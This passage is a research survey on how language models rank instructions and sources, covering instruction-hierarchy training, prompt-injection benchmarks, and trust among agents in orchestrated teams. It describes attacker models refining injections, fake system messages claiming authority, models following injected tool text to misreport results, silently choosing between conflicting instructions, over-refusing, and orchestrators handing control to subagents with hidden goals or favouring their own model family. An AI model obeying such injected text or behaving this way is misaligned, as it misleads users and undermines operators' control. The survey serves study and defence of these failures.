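An edit that removes a bias may also remove good judgement. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference from Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A vote for its own summary counted as justified if models from other families also judged that summary better. When the summaries had no author labels, steering the model along one internal direction overturned 97% of its unjustified votes for itself, but also 87% of the justified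 ones, so the edit mostly made the model vote against itself.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a milder side effect in Llama 3 8B. Applying a direction against agreement cut agreement by 89% on matters of taste where the model would otherwise agree with either side. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

Vennemeyer and colleagues largely avoided this problem, perhaps because they fitted separate directions for agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones. In their main model, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine of about 0.99) and nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Buchan used one direction for agreement in general and applied it at layer 8, which may have been too early to distinguish the two kinds of agreement.

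When Kumar and Chopra removed a direction for source endorsement, they found no loss of accuracy on exam questions or school maths. But their samples were small enough that they could have missed a loss of 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. They also didn't test whether the altered models still accept a source that is right.

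## Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers deliberately train models to rank messages by role, so that the same text carries different weight depending on its role. This attribution effect is intended, unlike models' deference to a "verified source" or their leniency toward their own patches.

Wallace and colleagues proposed ranking instructions by source in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). According to *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), the original ranking put the system message first, the user's message second, and the tool message, which counted as untrusted, last. If the system message says not to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. OpenAI later added the developer's message between the system message and the user's.

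### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec assigns an authority level to each instruction and to each of the company's own policies. Some policies are hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and others are defaults that they can. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. A hard rule prevents the model from helping a user make a bomb, while a user's request to be roasted generally overrides the default against abuse.

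Two instructions at the same level can also conflict. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions took precedence over implicit ones, and later instructions over earlier ones, under an earlier version of the Spec.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A saved note that the user prefers aisle seats is therefore evidence of the user's wishes, even though the note has no authority of its own.

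These are targets, and OpenAI admits that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted by the German trade site KIberblick in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

### From a conflict to a training signal

To train a ranking, a developer needs conflicts in which the right response is beyond dispute. Guo and colleagues define it with sets. Let $B_0$ contain every possible response, and let $C_i$ contain the responses that satisfy role $i$, taking the roles in order from system down to tool:

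$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each role can narrow the choice but can't reopen what a higher role has closed. Suppose the system message requires valid JSON (a format for structured data), the developer requires the word "kiwi", and the user wants plain prose with no JSON. The first two requirements are compatible, so the response must be JSON that contains "kiwi". No such response is plain prose, so the user's request drops out. If the user had asked for fewer than fifty words instead, the model should have satisfied all three. (Read literally, the formula discards everything a role asked for when one part conflicts. Guo and colleagues say that the model should ignore only the conflicting part, which amounts to giving each instruction its own set.)

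Their training procedure has four steps.

1. A language model writes a task with a higher-priority instruction, an empty slot for the lower-priority message, and a short program that checks the response. The researchers try each program on responses that should pass or fail, and review the remaining tasks by hand.
2. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It proposes a message, sees whether the model in training gives in, and revises the message, within a fixed budget of attempts.
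3. The model in training answers the finished prompt several times, and the program scores each answer.
4. An update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. The attacker then works against the updated model, so the attacks get harder as training goes on.

The update follows the policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(y)$ is the answer's score, the weights move in the direction

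$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Common versions of the method subtract the prompt's average score from each response's score, so the model learns nothing from a prompt it always passes. This is a good reason to tailor each attack to the current model.

Guo and colleagues kept the underlying tasks very easy. If a task involved difficult counting, the model would lose points for miscounting, and the attacker would learn to make the counting harder instead of making the conflicting instruction more tempting. They graded responses with programs rather than AI judges because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

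### What the training changed

A model could score well on tests with conflicting instructions by refusing whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, the training set includes harmless requests that only look forbidden, with system messages such as "Your password is: harmony. It is not confidential." Refusing these requests counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out of training, the average score for following the ranking rose from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in conversations about sensitive subjects fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

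The table compares GPT-5 Mini before and after training on the full set.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking followed, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe responses, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injections resisted, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Prompt injections resisted, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
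| System message followed over developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers were 127 remote workers who could keep refining their attempts, usually for a share of a $510 bounty. Their lower success rate is stronger evidence than the perfect score on the internal injection test, because that test used a fixed set of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against the finished GPT-5 Mini, the attacker's success rate climbed gradually.

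The model also improved on tasks that no simple program could grade, such as tutoring maths with hints that don't reveal the answer, or applying a safety policy to an ambiguous request. This matters because developers can't write a checking program for most real conflicts between instructions. But the training did not improve the model's handling of conflicts between system and developer messages in OpenAI's own test, and its answers in ordinary chats got somewhat worse.

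### Treating the lower message as data

A task has a goal, such as summarising a paper, and may have constraints, such as using three bullet points. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, noticed that existing training sets included conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but never between two goals. So they wrote pairs of text-processing instructions in which each instruction applies to the message containing the other.

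In one pair of messages, the system message tells the model to enclose the user's message in XML tags, which are markers that label a piece of text. The user's message tells the model to swap capital and small letters throughout the system message. The right response is the user's sentence, unchanged, between two tags, while the wrong one is "eNCODE THE USER MESSAGE INSIDE TEXT xml TAGS." Neither message looks dangerous or suspicious, so the model has to use the roles to decide which instruction to follow.

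Let $s_i$ be a system message that asks for operation $T_i$, and $u_j$ a user message that asks for operation $T_j$. The right and wrong responses are

$$y^+ = T_i(u_j), \qquad y^- = T_j(s_i)$$

The higher-priority instruction is the function, and the lower-priority message is its input, even if that message reads like a command. The researchers generated both responses by running code. They also used each pair with the roles of the two operations reversed, so a model can't succeed by preferring tags to swapped letters.

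They trained with direct preference optimization, which needs no scoring during training, only a better and a worse response to each prompt. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, the method minimises

$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta d}\right), \qquad d = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

The quantity $d$ grows as the model shifts probability from the wrong response to the right one. The constant $\beta$, here 0.1, controls how far the model should move from where it started.

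After training on 9,544 such pairs, two small open models did much better on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts. Each model's score was its performance with a conflict divided by its performance without one, so a model that gets 80% of tasks right normally and 60% under conflict scores 75%. Scores rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, with gains in every category tested. In one case, a coding assistant read a project's introductory file, which contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained one summarised the project and asked first.

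Adding the new pairs to 6,306 conflicts of the older kinds improved the score by 18.0 and 10.5 points over the older conflicts alone. Part of that gain could come from having two and a half times as many examples. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points either way. In a few cases the trained models scored above 100%, meaning they did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues count this as over-defence. They didn't test attacks designed against the trained models.

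### Users over tools

Models put system messages above user messages more reliably than they put user messages above tool outputs. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts in *IH-Benchmark*. On average, the models followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over a conflicting instruction in a tool's output only 69.6% of the time.

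| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| All 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |

All of these models now have newer versions, so the best scores probably understate what current models can do. The differences between scores are still informative, because all of the models did well when instructions didn't conflict (over 96% on average). Grok 4.20 shows that a model can put its operator's instructions above users' and still follow instructions in a web page.

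The models also resisted injected instructions to take actions more often than instructions to alter their replies. They resisted 94.0% of instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to change the language of the reply and 45.4% of those to misreport what the tool had returned. Misreporting tool results so often when instructed to is a serious weakness in an assistant that people use to read documents for them.

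Putting a detailed warning about prompt injection in the system message raised average resistance to tool instructions from 63.4% to 76.2%. Resistance rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20 but stayed at about 5% for Qwen3 235B.

### Position, role or label

A system message comes first and usually reads like a policy, so a model that follows it may be responding to its position or wording rather than its role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these cues in *Position, Role or Label?*. They tested 14 open models, most of them both with and without a reasoning phase.

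The researchers used harmless conflicts between instructions. In one, five sources each specify a different style for the field names in a data file: the operator's policy specifies camelCase, a configuration file specifies PascalCase, and the user, a tool result and a saved memory each specify another style. A response can follow only one of these instructions, so a program can check which one the model followed. Qwen3 8B followed the tool result. The researchers kept the wording of each instruction the same while varying its position, role and label.

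For each model family, the table shows how often replies followed the first of two conflicting lines, as a range across models and reasoning settings. It counts only replies that followed one of the lines.

| Conflict | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| User, tool or memory lines in separate messages | 11–31% | 19–40% | 42–49% |
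| System or developer line first, then another source | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When conflicting lines appear in one message, models usually follow the first. When the lines are in separate messages, the Qwen models tend to follow the later one, even if the earlier one is the operator's line in the system message. Qwen 3 followed the operator's line even less often than an ordinary first line. Only the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank instructions by source, followed the operator's line most of the time. That training may explain the difference, but gpt-oss also uses a different chat format from Qwen, and there are only two gpt-oss models.

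The first row shows an odd result for gpt-oss. OpenAI's rule is that the later of two instructions with equal authority should win, but gpt-oss followed the earlier one three times out of four. The experiment tested a user's instruction and a memory note in both orders, so a difference in authority between the two can't explain the result.

To isolate the effect of the role, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's line either in the real system message or in a user message with the same label, "Operator policy for this deployment". When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the line won less often in the real system message in every model and setting, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The surrounding text is a more likely cause than the role, because the chat software also writes descriptions of the available tools into the system message, right beside the operator's line. In formatting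 tasks, which had no such tools, the drop disappeared everywhere.

The role clearly helped gpt-oss when the operator's line came last. The line won 88% of the time as a real developer message, compared with 54 to 63% as labelled user text. The advantage of coming first was more fragile. When the researchers embedded the instructions in realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words, the gpt-oss operator line won 15 to 30 percentage points less often. Earlier probes by Ye and colleagues also suggested that position matters, since a real system message placed 100 tokens into the input barely registered as system text.

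When models followed one of two conflicting instructions over the other, they mentioned a conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of replies, so a user would seldom find out that the model had chosen between them.

### More levels than roles

A few roles can't express every difference in standing. A group chat may have administrators and ordinary members, all in the user role, and a coding agent may read instructions from the company, the project and a downloaded add-on. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each instruction a numbered tag and told the model which number takes priority. Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. For example, a programming task might include three tagged instructions, one to indent with two spaces, one with four spaces and one with a tab.

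The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. These low scores partly reflect strict marking, because a single missed instruction fails the whole task. In the half of the benchmark based on agent prompts, a task has about 13 instructions. A model that followed each one 94% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 45% of such tasks.

A controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that the ranking itself adds difficulty. They kept the number of winning instructions constant but increased the levels from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell in every model tested, by 7 to 24 points. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%, where it levelled off.

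The notation for ranks also affected results, although only the order of the numbers conveys rank. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored about 8 points lower on the programming tasks when the rule changed from "lower number wins" to "higher number wins". In another test, the researchers shifted the numbers by up to 3 without changing their order, and GPT-5.4's result flipped between pass and fail on 16.4% of tasks. Some of those flips may be ordinary variation between runs.

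### Authority and credibility

Having the authority to instruct a model is different from being a reliable source of facts. An airline's booking assistant, for example, can follow a passenger's instruction to change a flight, but it should not follow instructions that appear in the flight database. If the passenger says the 9:40 was cancelled and the database shows that it departed, however, the assistant should rely on the database. A model that used one ranking for both instructions and facts would either follow instructions in the database or accept the passenger's claim about the flight over the database record.

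Instructions and evidence also combine differently. In a hierarchy of instructions, repetition adds no authority, so a thousand web pages with the instruction "forward the user's email" should not outweigh one higher-ranked rule against it. Evidence does accumulate. Suppose a system message contains a factual claim, and such claims are right 95% of the time, which gives odds of 19 to 1. Nine tool results, each right 60% of the time, all support the only alternative. If their errors are independent, the odds in their favour are 1.5 to the ninth power, or about 38 to 1. With no other evidence, a reader should think the tools about twice as likely to be right as the system message, whereas a fixed ranking of roles would still favour the system message.

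Some statements involve both authority and evidence. When a user says "I want two bags", that settles the matter because the user has the authority to decide, while an old memory of "four bags" is only evidence of a wish that may have changed. The message "the administrator has approved this" is a factual claim about authority. A model should be slow to act on it, however plausible it sounds, because anyone who can write to the channel can write that sentence. One of the attacks that Guo and colleagues tested makes this kind of claim by inserting a fake system message that gives authority to the attacker. Agents that work in teams face the same problem when one agent passes on another's permission.

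### Changing only a statement's source status

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied statements of this mixed kind in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They built 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action, such as exchanging a customer's item. Each prompt included an added statement that either supported the right action or competed with it, and a marker that labeled the statement's source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this marker. A written policy defined which kinds of source could determine the decision.

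Across five open models, changing the marker changed the chosen action or one of its details in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% with a supporting one. The two figures are hard to compare because supporting statements had little room to change an action. The models already chose correctly 93% of the time without them. The statements also differed in form. In one task, the supporting statement reported that a customer had requested an exchange, while the competing one, "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items", was closer to a command.

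Most of the changes were in the right direction. Switching a competing statement from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of decisions and made 1.2% wrong. But untrusted statements still had some influence. The models' error rate was 6.7% with no added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing one and 12.2% with a trusted one. Following the trusted statement may not be an error, though, since the prompt then contains two trusted sources that disagree. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. With a competing statement, the marker changed 0.8% of decisions in Qwen3 4B and 15.0% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

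Removing good evidence could expose an influence that the complete prompt had hidden. In a baggage task, the user had authorised two bags, but an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3 4B chose two. When the researchers deleted the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also deleted the outdated preference, it went back to two. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of such comparisons. Liao and colleagues treat it as unauthorised influence, which it is under their policy. However, an old preference is a better guide to what the passenger wants than no information, and the revised Model Spec allows memories to inform such judgements, although the best response would probably be to ask the passenger.

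The experiment can't show whether the models took the marker to indicate permission or reliability. Liao and colleagues define their labels by permission, not truthfulness, but a model could reasonably discount a statement labeled "untrusted" for either reason.

### Whether one kind of training affects the other

Training a model to ignore commands in tool messages might also teach it to discount the facts in them, or to accept every claim in a system message. The training methods don't rule this out. In Chen and colleagues' pairs, the right response never depends on whether the lower-ranked message is true. Guo and colleagues' programs check whether a response satisfies the higher-ranked instruction, so a model that had learned to discount every claim in lower-ranked messages would lose few points. Some of their tasks require the model to find an item in a message, such as the latest city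 name, but not to judge whether it is correct.

Their checks for side effects wouldn't detect the problem either, because exam questions and maths problems contain no disputed facts from a tool. McCauley and colleagues' harmless tool tasks are a closer test. The models passed 98.3% of them on average, so they still use what tools return, but no user or system message in those tasks contradicts the tool. A direct test would be to give GPT-5 Mini the same factual claims from a tool of known accuracy before and after the training, and compare how much the claims changed its answers.

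Earlier results suggest that models haven't simply merged the rankings of authority and credibility. If they had, they should believe users more than the sources quoted to them. But in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues and by Kumar and Chopra, models mostly gave more weight to the credible source. One of these models, gpt-oss 20B, had been through hierarchy training and still followed the "verified source" far more than the user, though the source's claim was also worded more confidently.

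Smaller spillovers remain plausible, because when Shapira and colleagues warned models against deferring to the user, the models also became more sceptical of credible sources. But those warnings were given in prompts rather than through training, and both the warnings and their side effect concerned what models believe rather than which instructions they follow.

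## Simulated teams of agents

When several agents work on one job, a model called the *orchestrator* usually coordinates them. It splits the user's request into pieces, assigns each piece to another model (a *subagent*), reads the subagents' reports and decides what happens next. If a user wants to free space on a full disk, the orchestrator might ask one subagent to list large files, ask another to check that nobody needs them, and authorise a third to delete them.

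Names enter this process in several places. Before any work starts, the orchestrator sees a list of available subagents, often with the model behind each one. Reports arrive with the sender's name. If the subagents debate an answer, each one's prompt labels which earlier answer was its own. A message such as "the reviewer has approved this" names somebody with the authority to approve. A name can therefore affect who gets the work, who may change the files, and how the orchestrator judges a report.

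Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that work efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### Deference in a debate

In a *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. A majority vote decides the final answer. For *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2026) ran debates among five copies of the same open model. Each copy saw its own previous answer and one peer's.

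They counted only the cases in which the two answers differed. *Conformity* is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to its peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the share in which it keeps its own. (The two can add up to less than 1, because the agent may pick a third answer.) The researchers then repeated the debate without names. The agent saw both answers in random order, and nothing in the prompt told it that one of them was its own. Their measure, the *identity bias coefficient*, is the difference between the two versions:

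$$\text{IBC} = (\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy})_{\text{named}} - (\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy})_{\text{anonymous}}$$

A positive coefficient means that the names shift the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative one means a shift towards its own.

A two-agent example shows why the subtraction matters. Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as an amount of weight on each possible answer, and each answer the agent reads adds weight to that answer. Suppose an agent starts with 3 units on its own answer, A, and 1 unit on its peer's answer, B. With names, its own answer adds 1 unit and the peer's adds 3, so A and B end with 4 units each. The agent picks each half the time, so the gap between conformity and obstinacy is zero and the agent looks impartial. Without names, each answer adds 2 units, so A ends with 5 and B with 3. Conformity is then 0.375 and obstinacy 0.625,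 a gap of −0.25. The coefficient is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25, because the names shifted enough weight to the peer's answer to offset the agent's stronger initial belief in its own. Something like this happened with Mistral 7B on a set of very hard science questions, where the gap was 0.005 with names and −0.082 without.

Most of the effects were easier to see. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5 32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without names the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, which gives a coefficient of 0.584. The peer was a copy of the same model and no more likely to be right, so adopting its answer four times out of five is hard to justify. It also makes agreement less likely. If two such agents read each other's answers and decided independently, both would switch in 64% of disagreements and so still disagree. They would resolve about 31% of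 disagreements, compared with 50% if each ignored the names.

Of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, 18 had a positive coefficient, but some of these are too small to trust. Since the agents are copies, the anonymous gap should be zero on average, but it was −0.157 for both Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions and Mistral on school maths. Eleven of the 20 coefficients are larger in magnitude than 0.157, and all eleven are positive.

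A bigger problem for the interpretation is that the two prompts differ in more than their labels. The named version puts the peer's answer last and includes an instruction to update "based on the following other agents' opinions". The anonymous version shuffles the two answers and doesn't single out either of them. An agent that moves towards its peer in the named version may partly be following that instruction or favouring the last answer. Keeping the named prompt and swapping which answer carries the word "your" would isolate the label's effect.

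### More rounds, more peers and a real expert

The coefficient grew from the first round of debate to the second. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because agents build on answers that deference has already shaped.

When Qwen2.5 7B faced four dissenting peers instead of one, the coefficient fell on all four benchmarks, although the paper's main text warns that the bias can compound as peers are added. In the researchers' formula, each additional dissenting peer adds to the pull away from the agent's own answer. The drop may be a ceiling effect. An agent that picked at random from five unnamed answers, its own and four that disagreed with it, would already have a conformity of 0.8 and an obstinacy of 0.2. Since that gap is 0.6 and no gap can exceed 1, names could add at most 0.4.

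Removing the names made agents better at keeping right answers. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, the rate at which agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of useful corrections fell by 14.9%. But the accuracy of the final vote hardly changed in the three models where the researchers compared it. One agent's change of mind probably seldom changes the result of a vote among five. Choi and colleagues also prove that, in their model of belief, shifting weight between copies can't be expected to raise accuracy, because neither copy is the better source.

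That argument fails if one agent knows more than the other. Suppose a specialist is right 95% of the time and a generalist 80%, their errors are independent, and each question has two possible answers. They disagree on 23% of questions, and the specialist is right in 83% of those cases. A generalist that always deferred to the specialist would be right 95% of the time. If the names were hidden and it couldn't tell which argument was better, it would have to guess whenever the answers differed, and its accuracy would drop by 7.5 points to 87.5%.

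Choi and colleagues tried to test whether anonymity discards real expertise by using a "Doctor" agent on the medical questions. But the doctor was the same Qwen model with a different system prompt, and it was about 80% accurate, the same as a plain "Assistant" agent, so the test can't answer the question. The other agents adopted the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and the assistant's in 64%, and removing the names cut both rates by a third. A developer who knows that one agent is better could keep that information by replacing the agent's name with its measured accuracy on similar questions.

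### Which subagent gets the work

Names can change answers in a debate, and *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they also affect which agents an orchestrator gives permissions to. The orchestrator has four subagents and can't change files itself, so every change goes through a subagent it has authorised. Each of the 1,890 tasks contains a hazard, such as an add-on that does more damage than its description suggests. One subagent is risky because it has a private goal that leads it to ignore the hazard, go along with it or try to gain control. The other three serve the user.

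The orchestrator sees a list of subagents that either hides their identities or shows their models, their tiers (top model or cheaper one) or whether they belong to the orchestrator's own family. The identity information shown can be true or false. Eight orchestrators ran under up to three *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools and subagents, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. An AI judge scored the runs and agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 96.

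In runs where another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response 72.0% of the time, averaged over the 16 systems. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, under 3% of all runs, so the rates for single systems (from 48% to 100%) are probably based on a few dozen runs each. The average also doesn't show that names were the reason, since an orchestrator might stick with a plan no matter who proposed it.

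Comparisons between true and false labels are better evidence. The table shows the results under one harness, OpenCode, when the list reversed which subagents were labeled as belonging to the orchestrator's family.

| What happened in the task | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| Risky subagent received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
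| That response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| That response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The reversed labels nearly tripled how often the risky response reached the orchestrator, but raised its control over the outcome by only 7 points. So the labels mostly affected which reports reached the orchestrator. In some comparisons, the models behind the subagents changed along with the labels, which may explain part of the difference.

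Even after contradicting evidence had arrived, swapping the displayed model names raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%. Orchestrators also favoured their own model family when assigning work in teams drawn from several families. The subagent that actually belonged to the orchestrator's family received a share of tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split.

Requiring orchestrators to consult all four subagents reduced how often they adopted unsafe advice, from 63.8% to 33.5% of the tasks where some subagent gave it, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five points. A safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks with a dangerous recommendation, but it decided the outcome in 25.0%. Even when orchestrators had all four reports, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came after.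 Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

The systems that most often kept following a contradicted response did not cause the most harm. Under OpenCode, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 kept following one in 92% and 100% of cases but had the lowest scores for final harm. Mao and colleagues conclude that a low harm score can hide bad decisions about whom to trust. The low scores may also mean that acting on a risky subagent's response is often harmless, in which case the 72% figure overstates the danger.

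### Hiding names and proving them

Mao and colleagues tested three defences with one orchestrator, MiniMax M3. The first hid the names, the second (*attestation*) kept the names and proved them genuine, and the third required an independent check before any change to the files. Hiding names helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measures (eight under each of three harnesses). These measures cover the whole process, including missed warnings and failures to reassign work after new evidence. The table gives only the score for harm at the end, where lower is better.

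| Harness | No defence | Names hidden | Names proved genuine | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding names reduced final harm under only one harness. It made the orchestrator's decisions better without reliably making the result safer.

Proving that the models' names were genuine raised harm under all three, though only slightly under OpenClaw. Attestation stops an impostor from using another model's name, but it can't show that a genuine model has good instructions. In these tasks the danger comes from one subagent's instructions, so certifying its identity makes its risky response more credible but no safer.

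The forced check improved six of the eight measures under the OpenCode and Pi harnesses but worsened six under OpenClaw. The check can do little when the reports it needs don't reach the orchestrator, and orchestrators saw a safer response in only 20% of tasks under OpenClaw, compared with about 66% under OpenCode. The check also increased the time per task under OpenCode from 153 seconds to 341.

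### Relaying, approving and acting

An orchestrator that receives the message "finance has approved this payment" needs more information than the sender's identity. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs that agent teams often confuse: passing on a message, authorizing an action and carrying it out. Suppose an employee claims a $100 expense that nobody has approved. One agent may pass on a message that it was approved, without having the authority to approve it. Other agents have the authority to sign approvals. Another agent can ask the payment tool to pay, and the tool may or may not check the signatures first.

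For the approvals, they define an *authority cut*, the smallest number of signers whose agreement is enough for an action $x$. If $\mathcal{Q}_x$ is the collection of groups that may approve it, then

$$\kappa(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

The cut is 1 if one designated manager can approve alone and 2 if any two of three managers must sign. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each signer, the chance of a false approval is 10% under the first rule and 2.8% under the second. The number of agents that repeat the message does not affect these chances. The 2.8% figure is too low if the signers are copies of one model, because a single misleading report could fool them all.

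Zhu and colleagues paired tasks that looked identical, though the same claim was true in one and false in the other. They then added a cue about the identity of the claim's source, without giving the source authority to approve anything. When the claim was false, Claude Sonnet 5 never requested the protected action, with or without the cue, and Llama 4 Maverick requested it 98.3% of the time either way. Nemotron 3 Super's rate fell from 50% to 0% with the cue. But Nemotron requested the action 83.3% of the time when the added text was metadata with no bearing on authority, so its response to the identity cue may have little to do with trust.

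An earlier experiment in the same paper combined a verified identity with a delegated right to approve. This raised Claude's requests on false claims by 33 to 42 points, and Nemotron's by about as much. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts. Neither model could have told the true claims from the false ones, but both acted on a claim much more readily when it came with authority.

A system can block an action that a model requests. When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron and Llama still requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, while GPT-5.4 and Claude almost never did. The tool carried out none of these requests, because ordinary software checked every signature and rejected the invalid ones. This is what a developer wants from a payment system, but it results from the design and doesn't measure the models' judgement. The software also can't check whether an approved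 claim is true, so if enough signers are compromised, a false claim comes with a valid proof and goes through.

### How agents treat one another

Agents that share a workplace also decide whether to help one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven such situations. In one, a model's jobs filled a shared computing queue, and another agent couldn't progress unless the model gave up some of its places. In another, a subagent received hostile comments on its code, and the model in charge could comfort it or report the reviewer. The researchers call the behaviour they counted apparent *welfare regard*, because they can't tell whether a model acts out of concern for the other agent, and nobody knows whether that agent has any welfare.

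Claude Opus 4.8 helped or protected agents from its own family in 48% of cases and agents from other families in 36%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated its own family better, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. The preference varied with the situation. Claude showed almost no preference when it managed a subagent that had been insulted, and one of its other gaps disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

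The researchers tested whether Claude was responding to its co-worker's name or to the underlying model by mislabeling the co-worker in a resource-sharing task. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of runs when it was labeled Opus 4.8, and to Opus 4.8 in 15% when it was labeled GPT-5.5. Changing the real model while keeping the label fixed had no significant effect, even though the two models made their requests differently.

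In this attribution effect, Claude was deciding how much of its own resources to give away, not grading the other agent's work or deciding whether to believe it. Claude gave more to the model called Opus even though it rated both models' ability at about 75 out of 100, so the preference didn't come from a higher opinion of its relatives. An agent can thus judge a rival's work fairly but still treat the rival unfairly when they work together, much as the coding agents in *The Quiet Bundling* graded a competitor's code evenly and then chose their own company's products.

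The two kinds of bias also need different tests. A researcher can check a judge's score for a maths answer against the correct answer. There is no correct number of places for an agent to give up in a queue, so the researcher has to look for unequal treatment of agents in the same position. Some unequal treatment might be sensible if a model has good reason to expect a related model to cooperate, but Claude seldom gave such a reason. When it shared with a peer labelled Claude, it cited efficiency in 76% of runs, and when it kept the resources from a peer with another label, it cited the need to focus on its own task in 87%. Across all seven situations, it acknowledged being influenced by the other agent's identity in about 10% of the runs where that agent was a Claude model. The researchers saw only summaries of its reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

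Claude showed less favouritism when its role was clear. When agents shared software-testing capacity, Claude nearly always gave way if the system prompt made it responsible for every agent's progress, and almost never if the prompt made it responsible for its own service. The difference in how often it gave way to a peer labelled Opus and one labelled GPT-5.5 was widest when the prompt hardly described Claude's role.

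## Developers' tests of AI graders and monitors

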